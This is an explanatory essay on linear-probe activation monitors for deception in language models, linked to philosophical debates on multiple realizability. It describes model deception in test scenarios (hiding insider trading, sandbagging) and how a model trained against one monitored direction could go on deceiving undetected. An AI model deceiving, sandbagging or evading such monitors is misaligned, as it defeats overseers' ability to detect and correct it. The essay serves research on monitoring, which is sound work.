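# Whether safety-relevant concepts are realized in one place or many inside AI models

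## How a monitor reads a concept from a model's activations

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by computing long lists of numbers and turning the last of them into words. Developers can watch these internal numbers, called activations, as well as the words. An activation monitor is a small program that scores the activations for a concept, such as an intention to deceive, and raises an alarm when the score is too high. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that a model's output may look benign when the reasoning behind it is not.

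Many such monitors check for the concept in one fixed place. That works if the same kind of internal state realizes the concept, or plays its role, each time. If the state differs between contexts, a monitor built in one context may miss the concept in another. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar question about mental states and brains for decades, under the name multiple realizability.

Companies already use these monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the monitors now running on Google's public Gemini models. These monitors are cheap to run because they read activations the model has already computed, whereas using a second language model to check every conversation can double the cost of running the first. The best monitors in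 the paper came close to the accuracy of a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes how each layer updates the activation it receives by adding the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network, which transforms the numbers at each token separately. The activation at any layer is therefore a running total of everything the earlier layers have added. It also depends on the preceding text, so the same word gets a different activation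 after a different instruction, and deception monitors rely on this difference.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers, and each layer's activation has 8,192 numbers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is about 655,000 numbers for every token.

To find a concept such as deception, researchers mostly treat the activation as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions and look for a direction, a line through that space along which the point moves as the concept becomes more present. They mostly don't look for a single number among the 8,192 because, as Barez and colleagues report, a single number often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Looking for directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every concept has its own direction and an activation is roughly a sum of these directions in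 varying amounts, while in its weak form only some concepts have their own direction. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Several directions together span a subspace, just as two crossing lines span a plane. A subspace can capture distinctions that no single direction in it captures. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) uses subspaces of about 8 to 15 directions, chosen from the 100 along which the model's activations varied most.

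### From examples to a direction

Researchers don't know a concept's direction in advance, so they estimate it from labelled examples. They do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. A linear probe uses only one direction. Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied them to image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly at each deeper layer.

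*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common methods for reading a concept from a model's activations. The simpler method subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average activation of examples with it. The result is a vector that points from the first average to the second. A new activation's score is its projection onto this vector, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

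Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose two honest answers have the activations (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1), and two deceptive ones have (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1). The honest average is (1, 1, 0) and the deceptive average is (3, 2, 2), so the arrow between them is (2, 1, 2). Its length is the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, which is 3, and dividing by that length puts the scores in units of distance. Now a new answer arrives with the activation (2, 2, 3):

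score = (2 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 12 / 3 = 4

The honest average scores 1 on the same scale and the deceptive average scores 4. With the alarm threshold set halfway between them, at 2.5, the new answer triggers the alarm.

An answer at (2, −3, 1) scores (4 − 3 + 2) / 3 = 1, the same as the honest average. Yet it is about 4.2 units from the honest average, farther away than the deceptive average is. All of that distance is at right angles to the arrow, so the score does not measure it, and the monitor cannot distinguish this answer from an ordinary honest one.

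The other method is logistic regression. It starts with arbitrary weights, one for each number in the activation, and adjusts them until the weighted sum predicts the labels as well as possible. The weights again form a direction, perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and scoring works as before. If a number differs between the classes on average but also varies widely within each class, logistic regression tends to give it less weight than a plain difference of averages would.

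The recipes can yield different directions from the same data, and Bajwa and Poesio found that the better direction for reading a concept need not be the better one for changing the model. They tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. For deception, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller Meta model, logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar text. The difference of averages most shifted the model's own yes-or-no judgment of whether a transcript was deceptive, though it barely changed how deceptively the model then wrote. For sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed. A direction can thus be a good sign of a concept without being the state through which the concept affects the model's behavior.

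A monitor's designer also has to choose which layer to read. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe did best at layer 12 of 32, the sycophancy probe at layer 19, and a probe for high-stakes situations at layer 20. They suggest that directions for more complex concepts emerge in later layers.

### From a score to an alarm

Each token in an answer has its own score. The simplest way to combine these scores, which Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, is to take the mean. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system might block the answer or send it to a human. Averaging dilutes a short suspicious passage in a long text, which is partly why Kramár and colleagues built more elaborate probes. They also tried using two thresholds instead of one. The system relied on the probe when the score was very high or very low, and passed the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language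 model. This made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone.

A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more innocent answers. Designers often choose the false-positive rate first, which is the share of innocent answers the monitor flags, and then set the threshold to match. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, ran their probes over 10,000 samples of ordinary instructions and replies. They chose a 1% false-positive rate, so they set the threshold at the score that only 100 of the samples exceeded.

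When deception is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only one per cent of honest answers. Suppose a company screens a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. A monitor that catches 95 of the 100 will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct.

Researchers compare probes without settling on a threshold by using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive answers score 5, 4 and 2, and three honest ones score 3, 1 and 0. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above deceptive ones.

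AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, although a threshold of 2.5 would then flag everything. So a probe can rank well in a new setting and still fail as an alarm there, if all the scores have shifted but the threshold has stayed the same.

### The deception probe of 2025

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built the monitor that most later work starts from. It reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 22 of 80, along a single direction found by logistic regression.

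The best-known training set for deception probes consists of pairs of texts. The two texts in a pair contain the same true statement, written as if the model had said it, and differ only in the instruction before it. One instruction, as quoted by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The statement might be that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Casademunt and colleagues, who used the same training set, count 306 pairs.

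The probe reads only the activations on the statement, because the word "deceptive" in the instruction would give the answer away. It also skips the last five tokens of the statement. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and the words are the same in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from what the model has carried over from the instruction. The hope is that this difference represents an intention to deceive, but it could be something weaker, such as a trace of having just read the word "deceptive".

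Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on a second set of examples, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. They then tested whether their probes worked in more realistic situations, on answers that the model wrote itself. Yoo and Skapars, who reuse the material, describe three settings. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used insider information. The second is a follow-up in which the model has hidden this and is asked to confirm that it used none. The third tests sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and the model is told to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others.

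The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. The probe learned its direction from a few hundred encyclopaedia-style sentences and still generalized well to these tests, which is the best early evidence that one direction might detect many kinds of deception.

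The 1% false-alarm rate comes from ordinary chat, where nobody had a reason to lie. It could be higher when a model has a motive to deceive but answers honestly, and those are the cases a monitor most needs to get right. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, acknowledges that the probe may partly detect text *related to* deception. The probe fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. In other cases, the token scores looked reasonable but averaging them gave the wrong result, and at least one clearly honest answer set off the probe for no reason the team could find.

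Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, and found a false alarm. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and was asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. It answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They guess that the probe may treat honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

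The Apollo team also gave transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes, so the deception in these tests could mostly be seen in the text without a probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probes' performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". In later tests on other kinds of deception, probes built the same way did much worse, in one case worse than guessing.

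### The argument against a single direction

Such failures may occur because the probe was badly made, for example by training it on too few examples or on the wrong layer. Another explanation, described next, would apply even to a carefully made probe.

1. One concept, such as deceptive intent, is at work across the contexts that the monitor has to cover.
2. Within one model, different internal states realize that concept in different contexts.
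3. A single-direction monitor responds only to states with a large enough component along its direction.
4. Some of the realizing states have too small a component along that direction.

The monitor therefore misses the concept wherever those states occur. Proponents usually also conclude that several detectors with combined alarms work better. Each detector would be built for one context or type of case.

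Premise 3 is arithmetic, as the point at (2, −3, 1) showed, although "large enough" depends on where the threshold is set and how many false alarms the monitor's operator will tolerate. The other premises are open to dispute. If premise 1 fails, and what people call deception is several concepts under one name, the monitor will still miss cases, but because it was built to detect one concept and used to detect another. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only structure in the model that represents refusal, which is a reason to keep an open mind about premise 2.

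Premise 2 can also be true while premise 4 is false. Suppose deception shifts the activation by (1, 0, 0) in one context and by (0, 1, 0) in another. The two shifts are at right angles, so comparing them directly shows no similarity. But a monitor that reads along (1, 1, 0), halfway between them, picks up about 0.71 of each, which may be enough. Different realizers defeat a single-direction monitor only if no such shared direction exists or the training examples fail to reveal it. The conclusion about families needs further support, because each added detector brings its own false alarms and helps only with the kinds of case its designers anticipated.

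## What multiple realizability claims

The case against a single-direction monitor depends on the idea that different internal states can realize one concept. Philosophers developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, in a dispute about whether mental states are brain states. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines multiple realizability as the claim that one cognitive kind has, or could have, more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer. In his example, humans remember with the hippocampus, bees remember with structures called mushroom bodies, and people might one day remember partly with silicon chips. Water is the opposite case, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water.

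### Putnam's argument about pain

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the same way that water is H2O. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, replied to this identity theory in 1967, in a paper he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He did not think the theory was confused. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and temperature is still the average kinetic energy of molecules. So the fact that people know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains does not show that pain is something other than a brain state. Putnam thought the theory made sense but was probably false, roughly for these reasons:

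1. If pain is a certain physical-chemical state of the brain, then every creature in pain is in that state, and every creature in that state is in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain.
3. Their brains differ so much that they very probably share no physical-chemical state that occurs when, and only when, the creature is in pain.

Pain is therefore very probably not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

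Premise 1 states what identity means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* compares it to mass. If having a mass of one kilogram is the same thing as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing can have one without the other. Putnam took premise 2 for granted, but he admitted that premise 3 could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells into almost identical structures, and evolution might also have repeatedly produced the same pain state. He called this "an ambitious hypothesis". It is even more ambitious because identity theorists made the same claim about every psychological state. A single state that octopuses and mammals share but realize differently, such as hunger, would refute them.

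The argument works with possible creatures as well as real ones. If pain is a certain brain state, nothing could be in pain without that state, so the mere possibility of a silicon android in pain would refute the theory. Philosophers use "multiple realizability" to mean that different physical states could realize the same mental state. Multiple realization is the stronger claim that different realizers actually exist, and it needs evidence from real creatures or machines.

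A monitor misses deception only when the model actually realizes it in a way the monitor cannot read. Being able to conceive of a second realizer does not show that any monitor is failing. At most, it gives engineers a reason to look for such a realizer, for instance after they train the model further or put it to a new use.

### Why functionalists expect many realizers

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically leads to crying out, nursing the injury and wanting relief. Whatever state has these causes and effects in a given creature is pain, whether it consists of neurons or something else. Many everyday kinds are defined this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives Ned Block and Jerry Fodor's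 1972 example of a mousetrap, which can use any mechanism that catches mice.

Putnam made the idea precise with a machine table, a list of rules such as "in state 13, on receiving input 7, produce output 32 and go to state 3". The table doesn't specify what state 13 consists of, only how it relates to inputs, outputs and the other states. A physical system realizes the table if its own states follow one another in the same pattern. In Putnam's version the rules give probabilities. Suppose that, on a certain input, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.73. One person's brain fits this rule if brain state 5 leads to brain state 67 with probability 0.73 on the corresponding stimulus, and a computer fits it if two of its electronic states are related in the same way. Multiple realizability is therefore unsurprising to a functionalist, whose definition of a mental state doesn't specify what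 realizes it.

Putnam also pointed out that people judge whether an animal is hungry or in pain by its behavior. Similar behavior is some reason to expect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details. The same caution applies to deception probes, because researchers label an answer deceptive based on what the model wrote and the situation it was in. Two answers can both deserve the label without having similar activations.

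In 1988 Putnam turned the argument against functionalism. He argued that two systems can share a mental state while being in different *computational* states, so identifying pain with a machine table would fail for the same reason as identifying it with a brain state. This later claim is closer to the problem with monitors, because a language model can run on the same chips in every conversation while its computation may vary.

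### Fodor and the long list of realizers

Identity theorists could reply that pain is the state of being in either the mammal's pain state, or the octopus's, or any of the others. Putnam dismissed this reply in a sentence, and *Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) explained what is wrong with it.

Fodor's target was the view that psychology, economics and the other special sciences should all reduce to physics. On the standard account, reducing a law means matching each of its terms with a term from physics:

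- law of the special science: S₁ → S₂
- bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
- law of physics: P₁ → P₂

The arrow in the first and third lines means "brings about". The double arrows in the bridge laws mean that whatever is S₁ is also P₁, and vice versa. If all these laws hold, physics explains why S₁ brings about S₂.

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which are all physical events, but some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a check. Under the bridge law, something would be a monetary exchange if and only if it were P₁ or P₂ or P₃ and so on, with an entry for every kind of money that could exist. Fodor accepted that some statement of this form might be true but denied that it could be a law, because laws connect scientific kinds and an arbitrary list is not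 a kind.

To show why, Fodor combined two real laws. Sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate production or heat. Nobody would call this a third law of nature, because it adds nothing to the first two and nobody would study "sunlight on plants or friction" as a single phenomenon. Fodor thought much the same of a list of all the brain states that realize pain. Jaegwon Kim later went further, concluding that a mental kind with such varied realizers is not a proper scientific kind either.

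A family of detectors also amounts to a list that raises the alarm if detector 1, detector 2 or detector 3 fires. Fodor's argument does not count against using such a list, because an alarm does not have to express a law. But if the entries have nothing in common except that engineers have already come across them, the list gives no reason to expect it to cover the next case.

Fodor also used the variety of realizers to explain why psychology's laws have exceptions. Pain usually leads to avoidance, but this law would fail for any realizer of pain that lacked the usual physical connection to avoidance. A rule such as "when the model intends to deceive, the score along this direction rises" could have exceptions for the same reason.

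### Lewis's reply

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in a 1969 book review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a lottery. These three statements seem to contradict one another:

- There is only one winning number.
- The winning number is 03.
- The winning number is 61.

The contradiction disappears if each week has its own winning number, 61 last week and 03 this week. Lewis thought identity theorists could likewise say that pain has one realizer per kind of nervous system, one state in humans and another in octopuses. In his abstract of the review, in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he added that the states might differ even between individuals.

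Temperature is a precedent from science. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, it is a different quantity, and even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still regard temperature as a model case of reduction, carried out separately for each domain.

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, says that a human in pain and an octopus in pain are alike in that each is in whatever state plays the role of pain for its kind. But he holds that the particular state does the causing and that this shared property causes nothing. If meat cooks because someone fried it in Footscray, it does not also cook because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". Similarly, a probe can detect only the particular state that a model is in, and not the more general fact that *some* state is playing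 the role of deceptive intent, because that fact depends on the state's causes and effects.

Lewis's reply suggests making narrower claims about monitors. For example, the claim might be that a probe detects deception in one model, in a certain kind of conversation. That claim can be true, and it is useful if the monitor's operator can recognize that kind of conversation. How useful it is also depends on how narrowly the kind has to be defined.

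### Many realizers in one individual

Several philosophers argued that the kinds might have to be very narrow. Block objected in 1978 that if psychologists split pain into as many kinds as it has realizers, they would lose most of the generalizations that hold across all of them. Ronald Endicott added evidence from neuroscience in 1993. Injury, development and changing demands can lead one person's brain to carry out the same function with different structures at different times. Terence Horgan went further that year and suggested that a single person's brain, with the structure it has at one moment, might be able to realize the same belief or desire in radically different ways. He stressed that nobody knew whether this was true.

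Horgan's suggestion fits language models better than Putnam's octopus does. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one layer's activation into the next, and in ordinary use they stay the same between conversations. If deception looks different inside the model when the model plays a trader than when it plays a spokesperson, then one fixed structure realizes deception in two ways. Endicott's cases are more like a model before and after further training.

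### What deep learning adds

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call neural networks the most plausible examples so far of human psychological capacities in another physical form, citing speech recognition, language processing and object recognition. But they do not think these examples prove Putnam's claim of multiple realization. To prove it, someone would have to show that a particular network has the *same* capacity as a human, not just similar results.

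McGrath and Russin are more concerned with what would follow if the thesis were true. They reject the inference, drawn by many philosophers, that psychologists can ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore the hardware. They use chess to explain why. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Yet if someone had to work out the rules by watching, the matching size and shape of the pieces in the front row would suggest that they all move in the same way. Coconuts might not provide this clue, but it is still useful where it exists.

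So even if deceptive intent has countless possible realizers, researchers can still learn from one model's activations how that model realizes it. McGrath and Russin also deny that the usefulness of studying brains shows that each mental state has only one realizer. Similarly, a probe that works well on its tests has found something informative, but the concept may have other realizers that the tests did not include.

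### Across models, across contexts, and at the same time

McGrath and Russin compare brains with networks. Monitors require a comparison between networks or within a single network, and in that setting "the concept has several realizers" can mean three things.

Multiple realizability can mean that different models, say Llama and Gemma, realize the same concept differently. This matters to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about one model from experiments on another. It does not make a monitor miss anything, because the activations of two models may not even have the same number of entries, and engineers train a separate probe for each model anyway.

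It can also mean that one model realizes the concept differently in different contexts, which is what the argument against a single-direction monitor assumes.

Finally, one model may have several realizers active in the same answer. If they always occur together, reading one of them is enough. But if developers train a model until its score along a monitored deception direction stays low, a second state that also supports deception may remain, and the model may go on deceiving without the monitor detecting it. For the same reason, an experimenter who cancels one direction and sees no change in behavior cannot conclude that the direction played no part.

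Multiple realizability bears directly on a monitor for one model only when a concept has different realizers in different contexts, or several realizers at once, within that model. Evidence that two models differ, or that a model differs from a brain, doesn't show whether the concept has one realizer or many within a single model.

### What counts as one place

Whether a concept has one realizer or many also depends on what counts as a place in a model. A place could be a single neuron (a unit that outputs one number), a direction or a subspace, or a circuit (a set of connected parts, often in several layers, that together carry out some computation).

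A concept can involve different neurons on different occasions and still lie along one direction, much as a gas can keep the same temperature while the energies of its molecules change. Imagine a gas of two molecules, with energies 2 and 4 at one moment and 1 and 5 at the next. The average is 3 both times, so the temperature is the same. A real gas can have the same temperature in an enormous number of such arrangements, and one thermometer can measure it in all of them. Scoring an activation along a direction is like taking an average because both are weighted sums, so different activations can give the same score.

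In the same way, two directions can lie in one plane, and two circuits can add to the activation along one direction. A monitor that reads that direction does not need to distinguish between the circuits. But saying that a concept is in a particular place is less informative when the place is larger. Every activation lies somewhere in the full activation space, so an engineer would learn nothing from being told that this space is the one place for deception.

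An example from Lewis shows the opposite problem, in which there is one mechanism but no single direction to read. He imagined two calculators with the same wiring. When they add up a column, they store the carried digit in a register, a small piece of memory. A switch selects register A in one calculator and register B in the other. Lewis denied that the two machines therefore realize the carried digit differently, because in both, the digit is in whichever register the switch selects.

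A monitor for that digit would still have a problem. Write the calculator's state as three numbers: the switch (0 for A, 1 for B), the content of A and the content of B. Suppose the digit is always 0 or 1, and the register not in use may contain an old digit. Then:

| State (switch, A, B) | Is the machine carrying a 1? |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | no, the 1 in B is old |
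| (1, 1, 0) | no, the 1 in A is old |

No single direction with a fixed threshold classifies all four states correctly. The two "yes" states add up to (1, 1, 1), and so do the two "no" states. The two pairs therefore have the same total score along any direction, so the "yes" states cannot both be above the threshold while the "no" states are both below it. Two detectors together can classify all four. One subtracts the switch from A and fires above 0.5, and the other adds the switch to B and fires above 1.5. A single monitor can also do it by checking the switch first and then reading the selected register.

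## When two internal states count as different realizations

Counting realizations requires a rule about which differences between internal states matter. Lewis counted his two calculators as one realization, even though they keep the digit in different registers. Someone else might have counted two. No two activations are exactly alike, so if every difference counted, every conversation would contain a new realization of deception.

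### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things are different realizations of a kind only if they differ in properties that affect how they do the job that defines the kind. A red corkscrew and a blue one don't differ in this way. Shapiro thought a steel one and an aluminum one don't either, since both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork. A waiter's corkscrew has a single lever, while a winged corkscrew has two arms that the user pushes down. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* explains that Shapiro accepted these two as different realizations because they use different mechanical principles.

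The rule creates a dilemma for anyone who says that two states realize one concept in different ways. If the states share the properties that matter, there is only one realization. If they don't, there may be two kinds of thing rather than one, because few interesting laws will be true of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shapiro, who calls the laws that remain, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice, "numbingly dull". It also cites Colin Klein's 2008 observation that discoveries about brittle steel rarely apply to brittle glass.

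Premise 1 of the argument against single-direction monitors is that deceptive intent is one concept, and premise 2 is that different internal states realize it. The first half of the dilemma is an objection to premise 2, and the second half is an objection to premise 1.

A monitor can miss cases whether a concept has one realization or many. Suppose a guard uses a magnet to search bags for corkscrews. The magnet finds a steel waiter's corkscrew and a steel winged corkscrew, which Shapiro counts as two realizations. It misses an aluminum waiter's corkscrew, which he counts as the same realization as the steel waiter's corkscrew. Similarly, a probe responds to whatever separated its training examples, which may have little to do with how the model produces deception. So the number of realizations in Shapiro's sense doesn't determine how many detectors a company needs.

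### "Differently the same"

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later expanded the rule into four criteria, which they summarize in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, the American Philosophical Association. A and B are different realizations of a kind if:

1. one way of classifying things puts A and B in the same kind;
2. another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds;
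3. the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
4. the relevant differences between them in the second classification are distinct from the variation that the first allows within a kind.

Polger and Shapiro require that realizers be "differently the same". Digital and analog watches meet this requirement, because both are watches, a jeweler would repair them differently, and the mechanisms the jeweler distinguishes are what make both keep time. Two analog watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths do not, because that is ordinary variation among watches. A watch and an hourglass also do not, because an hourglass isn't enough like a watch.

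We can apply this to a hypothetical model whose activations have only three numbers. When it plays a trader, its activations on deceptive answers differ from those on honest answers by (3, 2, 0) on average. When it plays a company spokesperson, they differ by (3, 0, 2). The two directions are about 46 degrees apart.

The first criterion is that both sets of answers are deceptive. If the model treats the spokesperson's lines as fiction and isn't trying to mislead anyone, those lines fail the criterion and no further comparison is needed.

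The second requires classifying the model's mechanisms in a way that separates the two states. For example, different attention modules might supply the second number and the third. A difference in the numbers alone is not enough, because states with different numbers can still involve the same kind of mechanism.

The third criterion, that the differing parts must contribute to the deception, matters most. The second number may rise only because the deceptive trading examples mentioned money more often, and the third because the deceptive press statements mentioned accidents. If later layers use neither number to produce the false answer, the deception depends on the first number in both roles and there is one realization. The other two numbers are then irrelevant, as color is to how a corkscrew works. But if the false answer depends on the second number when the model acts as a trader and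 on the third when it acts as a spokesperson, the pair meets the criterion.

The pair could still fail the fourth criterion. Suppose the trader lies outright while the spokesperson misleads with true statements, and the second and third numbers account for exactly this difference. They would then explain why the model behaves differently in the two roles, but the criterion requires them to explain how it does the same thing in two ways.

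These criteria leave a lot to judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are different realizations, but accepted in their 2016 book that the two are different. Mark Couch objected that scientists within one field often disagree about how to classify what they study. This is a serious problem for language models, because the second criterion depends on a settled classification of the mechanisms inside them, and researchers don't have one.

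### Matching the grain

Some apparent cases of multiple realization come from describing the mind loosely and the brain precisely. *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1997) raises this objection to Putnam's comparison of humans and octopuses. Philosophers describe hunger so coarsely that both species have it, but describe brain states so finely that the two species could never share one. Multiple realization looks much less plausible when both are described at the same level of detail. In coarse descriptions, the same broad mental state goes with the same broad kind of brain activity. Fine descriptions separate the two species' brain states, but they also separate their hungers, since humans and octopuses seek different foods in different ways.

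Deception probes invite the same mistake. "Deceptive intent" is a two-word description, while a direction in the large Llama model is a list of 8,192 numbers. Suppose deception shifts the average activation by a vector of length 3. Because researchers have a limited number of examples, their estimate of each number in that vector is off by about 0.033. Each error is tiny, but together they have a length of 0.033 × √8192, which is also about 3. Now take two directions, estimated from separate samples of exactly the same kind of deception. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, will be about

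9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5

Two probes can be 60 degrees apart even when there is only one realizer. An angle between probes is therefore weak evidence of two realizers until researchers know how large an angle sampling error alone would produce.

The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* asks what a coarser grain would be for brain states. Vision, color vision and trichromatic vision form an obvious series from coarse to fine, but brain states don't form one. Activations are easier to handle because an engineer can treat two directions as the same if they differ by no more than sampling error, if they are close on a measure that accounts for how activations vary, or if one detector can read both.

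The engineer can also split deception into narrower concepts, such as "hiding an insider trade" and "protecting an employer's reputation". Each may then have a single direction, which restores the one-to-one match, but a monitor trained on insider trades will still miss the misleading press statements.

Bechtel and Mundale add that the right grain for a comparison depends on its purpose. A monitor's operator wants to know whether the alarm will go off. For that purpose, two states count as the same if the monitor catches both at a false-positive rate the operator can accept.

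A mismatch in the level of detail may not explain every case. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf (2011) compares early vision in different species and argues that different physical mechanisms converge on the same function, without describing the function more loosely just to make the cases match.

### Different parts with the same result

Shapiro's dilemma depends on the assumption that realizers which differ in relevant ways will produce different results. Kenneth Aizawa replied with cases of *compensatory differences*, in which one difference offsets another. A wire's electrical resistance rises with its length and falls as its cross-section grows. A second wire of the same metal with twice the length and twice the cross-section has the same resistance. The two wires therefore realize the same property despite differing in ways relevant to it.

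*The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa, 2022) gives an example from chemistry. A molecule's dipole moment is the imbalance of electric charge between its ends. Oxygen atoms pull harder on shared electrons than hydrogen atoms do, but hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have a dipole moment of zero, because the two atoms in each molecule pull equally hard.

Compensation can occur inside a language model too. Suppose a later layer responds to the sum of two numbers in the activation, and the model deceives when the sum reaches 4. The states (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all lead to deception, and Aizawa could count them as three realizers. A monitor trained only on cases like (4, 0) would read only the first number and give (0, 4) a score of zero. A monitor that reads along the direction (1, 1) adds the two numbers, as the later layer does, and gives all three states the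 same score. So one well-chosen direction can detect every realizer in a case of real multiple realization where the realizers all produce exactly the same result.

Aizawa answers the fourth criterion with a biological case. Transducin is a protein that passes on the signal after a pigment in the eye absorbs light. Its genetic variants probably differ in their properties, but they act after the pigments have responded to different wavelengths. People with different variants can therefore have the same ability to tell colors apart, so differences in mechanism don't always correspond to differences in ability.

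Carl Gillett has a more basic objection to Shapiro, about what realization is. On what he calls the flat view, a realizer and the property it realizes belong to the same object, and the realizer has the causal powers that define the property. If that is right, realizers with different powers can hardly realize the same thing. On Gillett's *dimensioned* view, the properties of an object's parts together produce a property of the whole, and no part needs to have any of the whole's powers. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett give the example of a potassium channel, a pore in a nerve cell that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks others. The channel consists of several proteins, none of which can do this alone, but their chemistry and arrangement together make a gate that does. Different parts might make an equally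 good gate, so the second half of Shapiro's dilemma doesn't follow. Aizawa and Gillett say that Shapiro begs the question by assuming the flat view.

Gillett also disagrees with Shapiro about the corkscrews. He holds that the bonded atoms of steel and those of aluminum are different realizations, because they produce the rigidity a corkscrew needs in different ways. A trace element that only tints the aluminum yellow does not create a new realization, because it does not help pull corks.

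Polger and Shapiro objected that on this view a difference of one molecule could be enough for a new realization. Aizawa answers that every claim about realization is relative to a level, so a difference between particles doesn't imply a difference between neurons. Specifying the level also helps with language models, because "deception has two realizers" is too vague to test unless it is narrowed to a claim such as "deception has two realizing directions at layer 22."

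### When realizations are too easy to find

The opposite danger is to accept any match between a concept and some internal states as a realization. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that if there are no limits on the matching, every ordinary object realizes every machine table of a simple kind. For example, suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r1 to r4. If "A" means "r1 or r3" and "B" means "r2 or r4", the rock goes from A to B to A to B, as the machine does.

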